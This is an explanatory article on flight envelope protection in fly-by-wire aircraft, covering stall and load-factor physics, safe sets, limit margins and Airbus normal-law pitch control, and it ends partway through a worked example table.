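# Envelope protection: enforcing physical limits on an operator's commands

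## What envelope protection does

Envelope protection is automatic action that keeps a machine inside its physical limits whatever its operator commands. Most of the operating experience comes from airliners. Suppose an Airbus A320 is descending through cloud towards an airport when its ground proximity system warns of high ground ahead. The pilot pulls the sidestick, a small hand controller beside the seat, all the way back and holds it there. On an aircraft without protection, that pull could increase the wings' angle to the oncoming air so much that they stall and lose much of their lift, just when the pilot needs to climb. The A320's flight control computers let the angle rise until it is slightly short of the stall and hold it there, so the pilot gets nearly all the lift the wings can produce.

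Airbus, in *Tuning of Low Speed Protections* (2023), tells crews to fly the manoeuvre this way, relying on the protection and pulling fully back as necessary. Without the protection, a pilot would have to stop short of the stall by feel, and few airline pilots have ever had to fly that close to one. The emergency still happens in modern aircraft. An easyJet A320 came close to hitting terrain on its approach to Hurghada, Egypt, on 2 February 2025, according to preliminary data that the French accident investigation bureau (BEA) published in *Serious incident to the Airbus A320 registered G-UZHA operated by EasyJet*.

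The operator is the person who commands the machine, in the imagined case the pilot. An operator may also be remote, as a drone pilot is. The requested command is the command before any limit applies, here the full-back stick. The permitted command is what the computers pass on after applying the limits. The envelope is the set of conditions in which the machine may operate, such as a range of speeds, angles, loads and positions.

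Sensors track where the aircraft is in the envelope. Small vanes on the fuselage line up with the airflow to show its angle, pressure probes measure airspeed, and accelerometers measure load. Actuators move the elevators, hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down. After each movement, the computers read the sensors again and correct the next one. This loop, called feedback, lets the system hold an angle through unpredictable gusts.

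Envelope protection depends on fly-by-wire control, in which computers and electrical signals replace the direct mechanical linkage between the stick and the control surfaces. According to Airbus, the computers process commands from the pilot or the autopilot, so the same limits apply to both.

### Stall, angle of attack and load factor

A wing produces lift by meeting the air at an angle, called the angle of attack. This is the angle between the oncoming air and the wing's chord line, a straight line from its front edge to its rear edge. It is separate from the angle of the nose above the horizon. An aircraft sinking fast with its nose level has a large angle of attack because the air meets the wing from below.

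NASA's *Effects of Inclination on Lift Interactive* explains that lift rises almost in proportion to the angle of attack up to about 10 degrees. At steeper angles, the thin layer of air next to the wing separates from the upper surface, and lift drops abruptly. This is a stall, which has nothing to do with the engines, and the angle at which it begins is the critical angle of attack. *Aerodynamics of Flight*, a handbook chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives a critical angle of 20 degrees for one wing section.

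Speed comes in through the equation for lift:

L = ½ ρ V² S C_L

where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed through it, S the area of the wing and C_L the lift coefficient, a number that depends on the angle of attack. At half the speed and the same angle, the wing produces a quarter of the lift. A pilot who slows down in level flight therefore has to raise the angle of attack to hold height, and in the end reaches the critical angle. Pilots speak of a "stalling speed" for this reason. The phrase can mislead, as the FAA's *Angle of Attack Awareness* explains, because a wing stalls when it exceeds the critical angle, however fast it is moving.

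Load factor is lift divided by weight, n = L/W, and its unit is g. It is 1 g in steady level flight and 2 g in a level turn with the wings banked at 60 degrees, where the wings have to carry twice the aircraft's weight. If nW replaces L in the equation, and C_L takes the highest value the wing can reach, the stalling speed comes out as

V_stall = √(2nW / (ρ S C_L,max))

so it grows with the square root of the load factor. In the FAA chapter's example, an aircraft that stalls at 50 knots in level flight stalls at 100 knots under 4 g.

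The same relation shows at what speeds a pilot can overload the structure. At 100 knots that aircraft, which stalls at 50 knots, cannot produce more than 4 g, because the wing stalls first. A light aircraft in the normal certification category has to withstand 3.8 g without damage and 1.5 times that load without structural failure, though parts of it may bend. Below about 97 knots, the wing stalls before the load reaches 3.8 g. Above that speed, the pilot can overload the structure without stalling. A protection system therefore needs to limit both angle of attack, to prevent stalls at low speed, and load factor, to protect the structure at high speed.

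Limiting the angle of attack can also limit how far a pilot can raise the nose, as it did on US Airways Flight 1549 in January 2009. The A320 struck a flock of Canada geese, lost thrust in both engines and glided down to the Hudson River. In the last 150 feet, the low airspeed engaged the angle-of-attack protection. When the captain pulled back to raise the nose for touchdown, the protection inhibited the movement, according to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* (2025), and the aircraft met the water at about 125 knots with an angle of attack of roughly 13 degrees. Everyone aboard survived, and the same protection let the captain pull fully back without risking a stall. The accident investigators concluded, in findings the FAA reproduces, that pilots would understand the aircraft better if they learned that the system may weaken their stick inputs in this mode.

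### Why a controller needs a model

The system must act before the wing reaches its critical angle, because the elevators take time to move and the nose goes on rotating for a moment after they have moved. If the angle of attack is 3 degrees below the limit and rising at 5 degrees a second, the system has 0.6 seconds to stop the rotation. It must therefore time the correction by prediction, using a model, which is a set of equations or tables that gives the machine's response to a command in its present condition. Some controllers run the model many times a second during operation. For others, engineers use the model beforehand to choose the thresholds and the strength of the correction, and the onboard computer only applies the resulting rule.

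A car approaching a wall is a simple example. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is the deceleration its brakes can produce. At 20 metres a second (72 km/h) and 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. Automatic braking can still prevent a collision if the wall is 30 metres away. At 20 metres, the car is still inside its envelope because it has not hit anything, but the brakes can no longer keep it there. The safe set is the part of the envelope from which the available controls can still keep the machine inside the envelope. Protection has to act at the edge of the safe set, which here is 25 metres before the wall.

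On a wet road the brakes might produce a deceleration of only 4 metres per second squared, which doubles the stopping distance to 50 metres. A controller that still assumed the dry figure would brake far too late. The difference between the predicted and real response is called model error. Designers allow for it by leaving a margin between the limit the system enforces and the physical limit.

The stall is the hard part of a wing to model. For a thin wing section at small angles, theory gives the lift coefficient as C_L = 2πα, where α is the angle of attack in radians. Under this formula, lift keeps rising with angle even past the stall, so a controller can't rely on it near the stall, where protection has to work. According to NASA, the stall point is very difficult to predict mathematically, and engineers usually find it by wind tunnel tests.

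Manufacturers then measure again in flight. Once Airbus has found the stall angle of a new aircraft at low speed, its test crews tune three values: the angle at which the protection engages, the angle that the aircraft must never exceed, and the angle at which the engines automatically add thrust. Airbus' *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* (2023) describes the separate tests needed at high altitude. There the wing begins to shake as the angle rises, and the limit is the angle at which the shaking becomes strong enough to deter the crew. This limit falls as the Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) increases, so a single stored angle would be too high for fast cruise or needlessly low near the ground. The crews first find the limit at a range of Mach numbers in a control mode without the protection. They then restore the protection and pull the stick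 back, up to its full travel, to confirm that the aircraft stays within the limit.

### Where in the chain of commands a limit can act

Several layers of control usually lie between a person's intention and a moving part. Each layer turns a broad command into narrower commands for the layer below.

| Layer | Example of a command | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Go to this destination | No route through closed airspace or below a minimum height |
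| Motion | Turn at this rate; hold this speed | Maximum bank angle, angle of attack, load factor or speed |
| Actuator | Move this surface; turn this motor; apply this brake | Maximum deflection, motor current or brake pressure |

A limit on goals can prevent trouble many minutes ahead, but it covers only commands that enter at the top level of control. A pilot who takes the stick, for example, bypasses the route planner. Limits on actuators apply to every command, whatever its source, but an actuator's position is a poor guide to its effect. An elevator deflection that barely pitches a slow aircraft can overload a fast one.

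Limits on motion suit most envelope protection because they use the same quantities as the physical dangers, though they need good sensors and a good model. The protections that Airbus lists for its airliners belong mainly to this layer. They cover angle of attack, high speed, pitch angle, bank angle and load factor, and a further protection adds engine thrust when the aircraft's energy runs low. The control laws, which are the rules in the flight control software, determine how the stick's position becomes a motion command.

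### From mechanical stops to software

Mechanical stops are the oldest form of protection. A block of metal keeps a lever or control surface from travelling too far, and the limit is the same at every speed. Protection that responded to the angle of attack came with jet airliners, after some serious accidents. On 22 October 1963 the prototype of the BAC One-Eleven, a British jet with a tailplane high on its fin, crashed on a test flight, killing all seven people aboard. It had entered a deep stall, in which the wake of the stalled wing covers the tail and the elevators can no longer bring the nose down.

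Accidents like this one led regulators to require stall protection on certain aircraft. One device, the stick shaker, vibrates the control column as a stall approaches and leaves the response to the pilot. Where a stall would be too dangerous to rely on the pilot's reactions, designers could fit a stick pusher, which pushes the elevator control forward at a preset angle of attack and stops once the angle has dropped enough.

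In fighters, envelope protection grew out of the use of computers to keep unstable aircraft flying. An aircraft with little natural stability is more agile, but it needs constant small corrections that a human pilot cannot make, so a computer has to make them. Since the pilot's commands already passed through this computer, engineers could add limits on angle of attack and load factor with little extra work. Pilots of fighters such as the General Dynamics F-16 could then pull hard on the stick in combat with much less fear of losing control, which was called "carefree handling".

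The A320 entered service in 1988 as the first airliner with full envelope protection in its flight control software. Airbus has made the protections standard on its later airliners, and the Boeing 777 and 787, Embraer's E-Jets and the Sukhoi Superjet have protections of their own. Airbus reports that accidents from loss of control in flight are 89% lower for the latest generations of airliners with such protection. The manufacturer's figure compares generations of aircraft that also differ in their displays, their engines and the training of their crews. It is consistent with a large benefit from envelope protection but cannot show how much of the reduction the protection caused.

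Other machines apply the idea to other limits. Antilock brakes release pressure when a wheel is about to lock, however hard the driver presses the pedal. Flight software on small drones caps the tilt angle and can stop the aircraft at the edge of a permitted area. Some factory robots slow down or halt when a person comes within a set distance. In such machines the command often comes from another program, and the protection limits it just as it would limit a person's command.

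### What the designer has to decide

Designers of any such system must decide which limits to enforce, who has final authority when a command reaches a limit, and what should happen when the system's information is wrong.

The choice of limits trades performance against safety. Setting them closer to the stall lets a pilot pulling away from a hillside use more of the wings' lift, but makes it more likely that a gust or a modest model error will stall the aircraft.

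A limit can be hard or soft, regardless of where it is set. The operator cannot exceed a hard limit, such as the A320's limit on angle of attack, while the protection is working. With a soft limit, the system warns or resists, but the operator can go further. For example, the Airbus H160 helicopter warns the pilot five to seven seconds before vortex ring state, a condition in which the main rotor loses lift, but the pilot has to act to avoid it. Airbus and Boeing have long disagreed about which kind of limit suits an airliner.

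Wrong information can make the protection itself hazardous by causing a false intervention, which is protective action when the machine is not near a limit. For example, if a faulty vane gives too high an angle of attack, the computers may push the nose down on an aircraft that is nowhere near a stall. Switching the protection off after a failure is also dangerous. It leaves the aircraft in a fallback mode, a simpler control mode with fewer protections or none, and a pilot who pulls fully back out of habit can stall it. On Airbus airliners the protections survive any single system failure, but certain combinations of failures can remove some or all of them. Airbus therefore makes an exception to its advice to pull without limitation. If a stall warning sounds, the crew must begin the stall recovery procedure at once, because the protection may have been lost.

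## Setting the limits to enforce

A designer first uses analysis and testing to find the physical limit, the point at which the wing stalls or the structure overloads. The designer then sets the enforced limit short of that point, leaving a margin. The protection has to begin acting before the aircraft reaches the enforced limit.

### Measuring the physical limit

Before the flight tests that find an aircraft's stall limit, manufacturers predict its behaviour from wind tunnel data and rehearse the tests in a simulator, as engineers and test pilots from Boeing and Airbus describe in *Stalling transport aircraft* (Bolds-Moorehead, Chaney and colleagues, 2013). Crews then stall a new type hundreds of times during development and certification, according to Airbus' *Stall Tests*. In a given configuration (a setting of the flaps, slats and landing gear), the stall angle depends only on the Mach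 number, so the tests yield one curve of angle against Mach number for each configuration. Crews also look for problems that occur before the stall, such as the nose pitching up by itself or a wing dropping.

At high altitude, the physical limit is the angle of attack at which shaking would deter a crew from going further. Test crews measure it at Mach numbers up to the highest the aircraft may use in service. At high Mach numbers, Airbus's protection stops the pilot at the angle where mild shaking begins, far below that limit. A crew swerving to avoid another aircraft may therefore feel some shaking while still well inside the limit. A large gap makes sense because the physical limit depends partly on what test pilots judge to be deterrent.

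Some limits vary with the machine's condition. *Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines the permitted load factor at each airspeed as the range between a lower and an upper curve. For an aircraft whose structure allows 2.5 g, the upper curve is

n_max(V) = min(2.5, (V/V_s)²)

where V_s is the stalling speed in level flight. If V_s is 120 knots, the structure takes over from the stall as the limit at about 190 knots.

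### Choosing the margin

The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2006) for the Airbus A380 set extra requirements for features that the existing rules did not cover. They list the effects that the margin must allow for. Abrupt manoeuvres can take the aircraft past the angle of attack at which the protection would hold it in steady flight. Sensors and airframes differ slightly between aircraft and change with wear. Gusts change the angle of attack without any command from the pilot. The limits must keep the aircraft out of danger under any appropriate combination of these effects.

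An upward gust of speed w increases the angle of attack of an aircraft flying at speed V by roughly w/V radians. A gust of 2 metres a second adds about 1.6 degrees at 70 metres a second, but only half a degree at 230, so the same gust uses up much more of the margin on approach than in cruise. Ice lowers the stall angle itself, and the FAA requires Airbus to verify that the protection can cope with whatever ice remains on the wing. The margin must also allow for inaccuracy in the model.

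Where manufacturing tolerances are large enough to affect the results, the FAA wants performance measured with the protection set to the lowest angle of attack the tolerance allows, where the wing gives the least lift, and handling assessed at the highest, which is closest to the stall. The agency accepts that in a rapid manoeuvre the aircraft may briefly exceed the angle at which it would settle, provided that it does not behave dangerously there. A margin wide enough to prevent every brief excursion would reduce the available lift at all times.

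The protection can change how much margin the structure needs. An airliner has a maximum operating speed, VMO, and a higher design dive speed, VD. Tests have to show that it is free of flutter, a vibration that can destroy a wing, up to VD. The gap between the two speeds covers accidental dives. In one manoeuvre used to set this gap, the aircraft drops into a path 7.5 degrees below its previous one and the pilot tries to hold that path for 20 seconds. Gravity alone could add up to about 50 knots in that time, ignoring the extra drag. On the A380, the protection reduces the pilot's nose-down authority at high speed, so the aircraft cannot hold the dive and gains less speed.

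Airbus' *Tuning of High Speed Protections* (2023) explains that a smaller gap allows a lower VD for the same VMO, which reduces the loads the structure must carry and saves significant weight. The lighter structure depends on software, so the FAA requires the protection to fail less than once in 100,000 flight hours. It accepts up to one failure in 1,000 hours if the system alerts the pilots, the flight manual includes instructions to slow down until they have restored the gap, and no aircraft departs with the protection not working.

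### The A380's attitude limits

The A380 also limits attitude, the aircraft's orientation relative to the horizon. In the normal control mode, it cannot pitch more than 30 degrees up or 15 degrees down, or bank more than 67 degrees.

The nose-up limit guards against loss of airspeed. In a 30-degree climb, gravity pulls the aircraft backwards along its flight path with a force equal to half its weight. Airliner engines cannot match that force for long, so the aircraft slows towards a stall. The nose-down limit guards against excessive speed and rapid loss of height. In a 15-degree descent, about a quarter of the weight pulls the aircraft forwards, and it can soon exceed its maximum speed.

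In a level turn at bank angle φ, only a fraction cos φ of the lift holds the aircraft up, so the load factor on the wings is 1/cos φ.

| Bank angle | Place in the A380's limits | Load factor in a level turn | Share of lift acting upwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33° | Tendency to roll back begins | 1.19 g | 84% |
| 45° | Largest bank above maximum operating speed | 1.41 g | 71% |
| 65° | Bank that the FAA requires the limits to allow | 2.37 g | 42% |
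| 67° | Largest bank at or below maximum operating speed | 2.56 g | 39% |

The load factor is a likely reason for the figure of 67 degrees. The FAA requires the aircraft to have a positive load limit of at least 2.5 g with its flaps retracted. At 2.5 g, an aircraft can hold height in a bank of up to 66.4 degrees. In a steeper bank, it has to descend or exceed 2.5 g.

The threshold at 33 degrees protects against a bank the crew has not noticed. Moving the A380's sidestick sideways commands a rate of roll, so in shallow turns the aircraft keeps its bank when the pilot releases the stick. Beyond 33 degrees it tends to roll back, and the pilot must hold the stick over to stay in the turn. Without this tendency, the aircraft could remain steeply banked if the crew did not notice, while its nose dropped and its speed rose.

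Above maximum operating speed, the 45-degree bank limit leaves more lift for pulling out of a dive. At that angle, 71% of the lift acts upwards, compared with 39% at 67 degrees.

The FAA also requires that the limits not prevent a bank of 65 degrees or the pitch attitudes needed in an emergency, and that they leave room for a normal take-off on all engines. Engineers monitored the limiting functions throughout the flight tests of the earlier A320, A330 and A340, and the agency expected the same monitoring on the A380 to show that the chosen angles were appropriate.

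### Why the present state is not enough

A limit on attitude or speed applies to the machine's condition at one instant, so a machine can be inside its envelope but outside its safe set. For example, a vehicle may be within its speed limit while approaching a wall 10 metres away at 10 metres per second. If its brakes can slow it by at most 4 metres per second squared, it needs 12.5 metres to stop and will not be able to stop in time.

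With initial speed v and constant deceleration a, the vehicle stops after a time v/a. The distance it covers is

v × (v/a) − ½a × (v/a)² = v²/(2a)

which here is 100/8, or 12.5 metres. The vehicle has only 10. Even with the brakes fully on from this moment, it hits the wall at about 4.5 metres a second. To avoid the wall it needed a distance d of at least v²/(2a) when braking began.

This inequality defines the safe set. While the vehicle moves towards the wall, the safe set contains every combination of distance and speed for which

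d ≥ v²/(2a)

and when it is stationary or moving away, any distance of zero or more will do. At 10 metres, the highest safe speed is √(2 × 4 × 10), about 8.9 metres a second. A fixed stopping line would serve badly. Drawn 12.5 metres from the wall, it would be correct at 10 metres a second, too late at 15, and needlessly early at 2, when the vehicle can stop in half a metre.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) derives the same boundary and calls the states between it and the wall "inevitable collision states". It also describes a wingman that is just over the 30-metre minimum distance from the lead aircraft but may be closing too fast to turn, climb or descend in time. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) explains that a mobile robot's safe set also depends on the robot's heading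 and how nearby objects are moving.

The general property behind these examples is controlled invariance. A set of states is controlled invariant if, from every state in the set, the machine's controls can keep it in the set for all future time. Let x be the state (here distance and speed), u the command, U the set of commands the actuators can carry out, and C the envelope. A set S within C is controlled invariant if

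for every x(0) ∈ S, there exists u(t) ∈ U such that x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0.

The definition requires only that a suitable series of commands exist. A driver can still leave the safe set by accelerating at its edge, so a protection system has to replace the command there, using algorithms such as the safety filters described later.

The braking example satisfies the definition, and a short calculation confirms it. Let h = d − v²/(2a), which is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside it. Under full braking, the distance changes at a rate of −v and the speed at a rate of −a, so h changes at the rate

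−v − (v/a)(−a) = 0.

If the vehicle is at the edge of the safe set, full braking keeps it on the edge until it stops exactly at the wall. With any weaker braking, h becomes negative and a collision is inevitable. The protection can therefore permit only full braking at the edge, and the driver has a choice of commands only inside it.

The same machine can have many controlled invariant sets. If a designer assumes gentle braking of 2 metres per second squared, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop. The resulting set is valid but smaller than necessary, and the system would intervene twice as far from the wall as necessary. The largest controlled invariant set is called the viability kernel. For a vehicle approaching a wall, it can be found with one line of algebra. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it is difficult to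 compute for nonlinear machines with limited controls, a class that includes aircraft. Designers often settle for a smaller set that they can verify.

A vehicle that can park can easily meet the requirement to stay safe "for all future time". An aeroplane has to keep moving, so its indefinitely safe state may be a circle it can fly repeatedly, as Hobbs and colleagues suggest. At 100 metres a second and 30 degrees of bank, the circle is about 3.5 kilometres across. In a narrower valley, the aircraft would have to bank more steeply, slow down or climb out.

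The stopping-distance formula also shows where angle-of-attack protection has to begin. If the angle is rising at a rate q, and the elevators can slow that rise at a rate of at most b, the angle grows by a further q²/(2b) before it stops. With q at 5 degrees per second and b at 10 degrees per second squared, that is 1.25 degrees. A delay of a tenth of a second in the sensors and actuators adds half a degree, so the protection has to act at least 1.75 degrees below the enforced limit, and earlier still to give the smooth onset the FAA requires. But starting much earlier would interfere with ordinary flying, and Airbus tunes its low-speed protection to remain inactive in normal operations.

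### When limits conflict

Limits that are reasonable on their own can still conflict. Suppose an aircraft is flying towards a ridge at 1.22 times its stalling speed. Its wings can produce at most 1.5 g at that speed, but clearing the ridge would take 1.7 g. No command satisfies both the stall limit and the limit on distance to terrain.

Here the stall limit should come first, even though the ridge is the more obvious danger. Lift falls beyond the critical angle of attack, so exceeding the stall limit would leave the aircraft with less than 1.5 g and a worse chance of clearing the ridge. The best available response is to hold the largest usable angle and add thrust.

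The order is harder to settle when the second limit is structural. If an aircraft needs 2.8 g to miss a ridge and its protection stops at 2.5 g, pulling harder would help. The structure has a reserve beyond its limit load, and bending the wing is better than hitting the ridge. But the system would need to detect the ridge reliably, because a false terrain warning could lead it to overstress a sound aircraft.

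Limits can conflict even when the machine is inside the safe set for each one. Consider a car that has just enough room to stop before a wall, with a lorry close behind it. The car can avoid the wall by braking hard or avoid the lorry by maintaining speed, but not both. The designer therefore has to find the states from which a single series of commands respects all the limits. The limits still need an order of priority, because a gust or a failure can push the machine outside this common set.

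The FAA requires that the A380 show no "adverse coupling" or "adverse priority" when several limits engage at once, but it leaves the order of priority to the manufacturer. The agency's load-factor requirement applies "in the absence of other limiting factors", and Boeing objected that this phrase would let Airbus ignore the requirement whenever another limit was active. The FAA kept the phrase, replying that other factors could set the upper bound on the load factor and that the requirement dealt only with the lower bound. Some such exception is needed at low speed, because a wing that stalls at 1.5 g cannot supply 2.5 g.

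Priority can also mean doing things in the right order. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000. Hobbs and colleagues recount that its automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and then pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Levelling the wings first directed their lift upwards, whereas pulling hard while steeply banked would have used much of it to turn the aircraft.

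### What a wide margin costs

The aircraft approaching the ridge shows how much performance a wide margin can take away. Its wings can produce 1.5 g of lift, of which 1 g supports its weight and 0.5 g accelerates it upwards. If the margin on angle of attack reduces maximum lift by a tenth, the wings can produce only 1.35 g, and the upward acceleration falls by 30%. In three seconds the aircraft would rise about 15 metres instead of 22, ignoring the time it takes to pitch up and any loss of speed. The margin also raises the minimum speed for level flight by about 5%.

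Regulators therefore set minimum capabilities as well as safety limits, so a designer can't meet the safety requirements simply by making the aircraft unresponsive. The FAA requires the A380's load protection to allow at least the range from −1 g to 2.5 g with the flaps and slats retracted, and from 0 g to 2 g with them extended.

How much capability a pilot needs in an emergency is debatable. On many aircraft with mechanical controls, the pilot can pull beyond the structural design limit over a large part of the envelope. Some pilots had come to value this extra capability for avoiding collisions and recovering from upsets, in which the aircraft reaches an extreme attitude or speed. The A380's load limit removes this capability. Airbus responded with research that, according to the FAA's summary, found that pilots rarely, if ever, use it to avoid collisions. The research also found that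 other features of Airbus's flight controls would have prevented most, if not all, of the recorded upsets in which pilots exceeded the design limit during recovery.

These findings suggest that the lost capability is small, but Airbus had an interest in the answer, and its second finding is a judgement about what would have happened on a different aircraft. "Rarely, if ever" also allows for a case in which an extra half g would have mattered. Without the limit, though, a startled pilot could break an intact aircraft by pulling too hard.

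## Translating the operator's command

How hard a 2.5 g limit is to enforce depends on what the pilot's stick controls. When the stick sets the elevator angle, as it does on an aircraft with mechanical controls, the load factor added by a given deflection grows roughly with the square of the airspeed. If 5 degrees of elevator adds 0.5 g at 80 metres a second, it adds about 2 g at 160, which takes an aircraft in level flight from 1 g to 3 g. A computer that enforces the limit by restricting the elevator therefore needs a cap that changes with the aircraft's speed, weight and balance. An error in any of these values can make the cap too high or too low.

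Now suppose the stick requests a load factor, n_req. The permitted command is then

n_perm = min(2.5, max(−1, n_req))

at every speed and weight. The computer compares the measured load factor with n_perm and moves the elevator until the two agree. It still needs a model to decide how strongly the elevator should respond, but a modest error in that model makes the response sluggish or jerky and leaves the limit where it was. The aircraft can still overshoot the permitted value for a moment, so the FAA requires damping and overshoot to suit the manoeuvre and the limit in question.

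### What each type of command leaves to the computer

The further a command is from the actuators, the more the computer has to work out for itself.

| Type of command | What the operator controls | What the computer decides | Limits it can apply directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuator position | A control surface or motor | Little or nothing | Deflection, motor output |
| Rotation rate | How fast the machine pitches or rolls | Surface or motor positions | Pitch rate, roll rate |
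| Load factor | How sharply the flight path bends | Elevator and trim | Load factor |
| Angle of attack | How much of the wing's lift to use | Elevator | Angle of attack |
| Velocity | Speed and direction of travel | Attitude and thrust | Speed, rate of climb or descent |
| Waypoint | Where to go | Path, speed, attitude and thrust | Permitted area, height |

The computer can enforce some limits by capping the operator's request at a fixed value. That doesn't work when the request controls how fast the limited quantity changes. Even a slow pitch rate, for example, will take the nose past the 30-degree attitude limit if the pilot holds it long enough. According to Albright's (2015) summary of Airbus's 2005 training manual for the A330 and A340, the computers start reducing the pitch rate 5 degrees before the attitude limit, so that the aircraft stops there without overshooting. If the reduction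 is linear, a pilot who requests 5 degrees a second gets the full rate at 25 degrees nose-up, 2 degrees a second at 28, and none at 30.

Airbus's pitch control has to handle several quantities that a load-factor command does not limit directly, including attitude, airspeed and angle of attack.

### Pitch control in Airbus normal law

Normal law is the control mode that Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners use when their systems are working. The details below come from documents on several aircraft types, which share the scheme but differ in some numbers.

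When an A380 pilot pulls the stick back, the elevator first moves to produce the requested load factor. The elevator and the stabiliser, the larger tail surface it is hinged to, then move together to trim the aircraft, balancing it so that it needs no further stick input. According to the FAA, the aircraft keeps the resulting flight path until the pilot gives another command.

The geometry is simple. At speed V, a load factor n bends a nearly level flight path upwards at a rate of

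(n − 1)g / V

radians per second, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. A pull of 1.2 g at 150 metres a second raises the path by about 0.75 degrees a second. After four seconds the aircraft is climbing at 3 degrees. If the pilot then lets go, the computers return to 1 g and the 3-degree climb continues.

Load factor is an awkward thing to command at low speed. Pitching at 1 degree a second takes an extra 0.41 g at 230 metres a second but only 0.12 g at 70, so a pilot on approach would be working with very small differences in load. Albright reports that the A330 and A340 respond to the stick mainly with a pitch rate at low speed and with a load factor at high speed. Control engineers call such a blend C*, and a common form is

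C* = n + (V_c / g) q

where q is the pitch rate in radians per second and V_c is a fixed crossover speed. In a steady pull-up, the pitch-rate term equals (n − 1)V_c/V. It therefore outweighs the change in load factor below the crossover speed and matters less above it.

The load-factor protection in that manual keeps the aircraft between −1 g and 2.5 g when its flaps and slats are retracted, and between 0 g and 2 g when they are extended. These match the minimum ranges that the FAA set for the A380. The FAA also describes the A380's protection as preventing the pilot from exceeding the structural limit load. For an aircraft with a structural limit of 2.5 g, the two requirements leave the designer almost no choice about where to set the protection limit. If a manufacturer did set it beyond the structural limit, the FAA would want the stick to resist firmly enough to deter the pilot from exceeding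 the structural limit by accident.

Airline pilots rarely fly by load factor. According to Albright's summary, in an emergency they tend to pull hesitantly at first and then too aggressively. Pulling fully back after a terrain warning avoids both errors, because the aircraft reaches the maximum load factor as quickly as possible without exceeding it. As the aircraft climbs and slows, its wings reach their maximum angle of attack before they can produce 2.5 g, and the angle-of-attack protection takes over.

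Below 100 feet on approach, the A330 and A340 go back to a simpler command in which the stick sets the elevator position, and automatic trimming stops. The computers also add a nose-down input, so the pilot has to pull gently to raise the nose for landing, as on a conventional aircraft.

### From load factor to angle of attack

A load-factor limit cannot prevent a stall by itself, because an aircraft slowing in level flight stays at 1 g all the way to the critical angle. At an angle that Airbus calls AlphaProt, the protection therefore changes what the stick requests. NTSB (2025), the US accident investigators' report on Flight 1549, explains that beyond this threshold on the A320 the angle of attack is proportional to the stick's deflection. If s is the backward deflection, from 0 at neutral to 1 fully back, the permitted angle is

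α_perm = α_prot + s(α_max − α_prot)

where α_max is AlphaMax, the angle Airbus sets as the one not to exceed. The pilot can now ask directly for a share of the wing's remaining lift, and the end of the stick's travel coincides with the limit. Pushing the stick forward still reduces the angle, as the FAA requires.

A neutral stick also changes meaning at the threshold, from a command to keep the present flight path to a command to hold AlphaProt, even if the aircraft has to descend. If the pilot lets go of the stick in level flight at idle thrust, the aircraft will therefore hold its height until it slows past the threshold, then descend.

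Other settings change along with the command. On the A330 and A340, Albright notes, automatic trim stops at AlphaProt, the speed brakes retract if extended, and the bank limit falls from 67 to 45 degrees. The FAA accepts some drop of the nose as the angle of attack settles at its maximum, but the drop must be smooth and slow enough that a pilot is unlikely to mistake it for a stall.

Full back stick does not always produce the maximum permitted angle of attack. On Flight 1549, a damping term weakened the captain's input. This term resists the phugoid, a slow oscillation in which an aircraft repeatedly climbs and slows, then descends and speeds up. Damping makes it easier to hold a steady speed at a high angle of attack, but it can counteract a pilot's attempt to raise the nose just before touchdown.

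### Alpha floor

Limiting the angle of attack keeps the wing from stalling but does not replace lost energy. With the engines at idle, an aircraft held at its maximum angle sinks, so alpha floor adds thrust when the angle passes a set value. On the A330 and A340, that value lies between AlphaProt and AlphaMax.

On the A320, the position of the thrust levers normally sets the most thrust that the automatic throttle may use. Under the FAA's 1988 conditions for that aircraft, alpha floor is the exception and takes the engines to full thrust wherever the levers are. The same document lists two engines of 25,000 pounds of thrust each and a maximum take-off weight of 162,037 pounds, so full thrust at sea level is about 31% of that weight. If drag at a high angle of attack were 10% of the weight, about 20% would remain for climbing, enough for a climb of 11 or 12 degrees. The real angle would be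 lower, since thrust falls as an aircraft gathers speed.

Alpha floor and the angle-of-attack limit are separate systems. When Boeing suggested that a failure of alpha floor should require a stall warning on the A380, the FAA replied that such a failure should not affect the limit and so would not increase the risk of a stall. The aircraft would lose the automatic thrust that helps it climb away.

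### High-speed protection

Airspeed also builds up over time, so a moderate nose-down command will eventually produce an excessive speed. Normal law therefore changes the pilot's pitch request as the aircraft accelerates. Albright reports that on the A330 and A340, the computers add a nose-up demand of up to 1.75 g once the aircraft passes VMO, its maximum operating speed, or MMO, the equivalent Mach number. If the pilot keeps pushing forward, the stick's ability to lower the nose decreases smoothly, reaching zero at about VMO plus 16 knots, or MMO plus 0.04.

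Pulling 1.75 g at 180 metres a second raises the flight path by 2.3 degrees a second, enough to level out from a 10-degree dive in a little over four seconds. If the pilot releases the stick in a dive, the aircraft goes slightly past VMO and returns to its normal speed range by itself. If the pilot holds the stick fully forward, the aircraft goes well past VMO but stays below the design dive speed. The protection also rolls the wings level if the pilot releases the stick in a turn, which reduces the chance of a spiral dive.

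The FAA requires that the A380's high-speed protection not interfere with reaching any speed up to the overspeed warning during routine flight. Not every limit in normal law applies equally to the pilot and the autopilot. Airbus says that high-speed protection on its fly-by-wire aircraft is not active while the autopilot is engaged. The autopilot keeps tracking its target through a small overspeed and disconnects if the excess is large or lasts too long. Airbus advises crews who exceed VMO to follow the procedure without overreacting and to leave the autopilot on.

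### A slowing aircraft, second by second

The example below uses invented figures for an airliner in level flight with its flaps out. The automatic throttle is off, because on the A330 and A340 it would not let the speed fall as far as it does here. Thrust is low enough that the aircraft loses 1 knot a second, the rate the FAA has manufacturers use when they measure an aircraft's minimum speed. The wing would produce no lift at an angle of attack of −4 degrees, and lift increases in proportion to the angle above that. The pilot wants to hold height and pulls back only when needed to do so.

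| Time | Speed | Angle of attack | Stick | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 150 knots | 5° | Neutral | The computers trim the aircraft to keep its path level |
| 20 s | 130 knots | 8° | Neutral | The path is still level |
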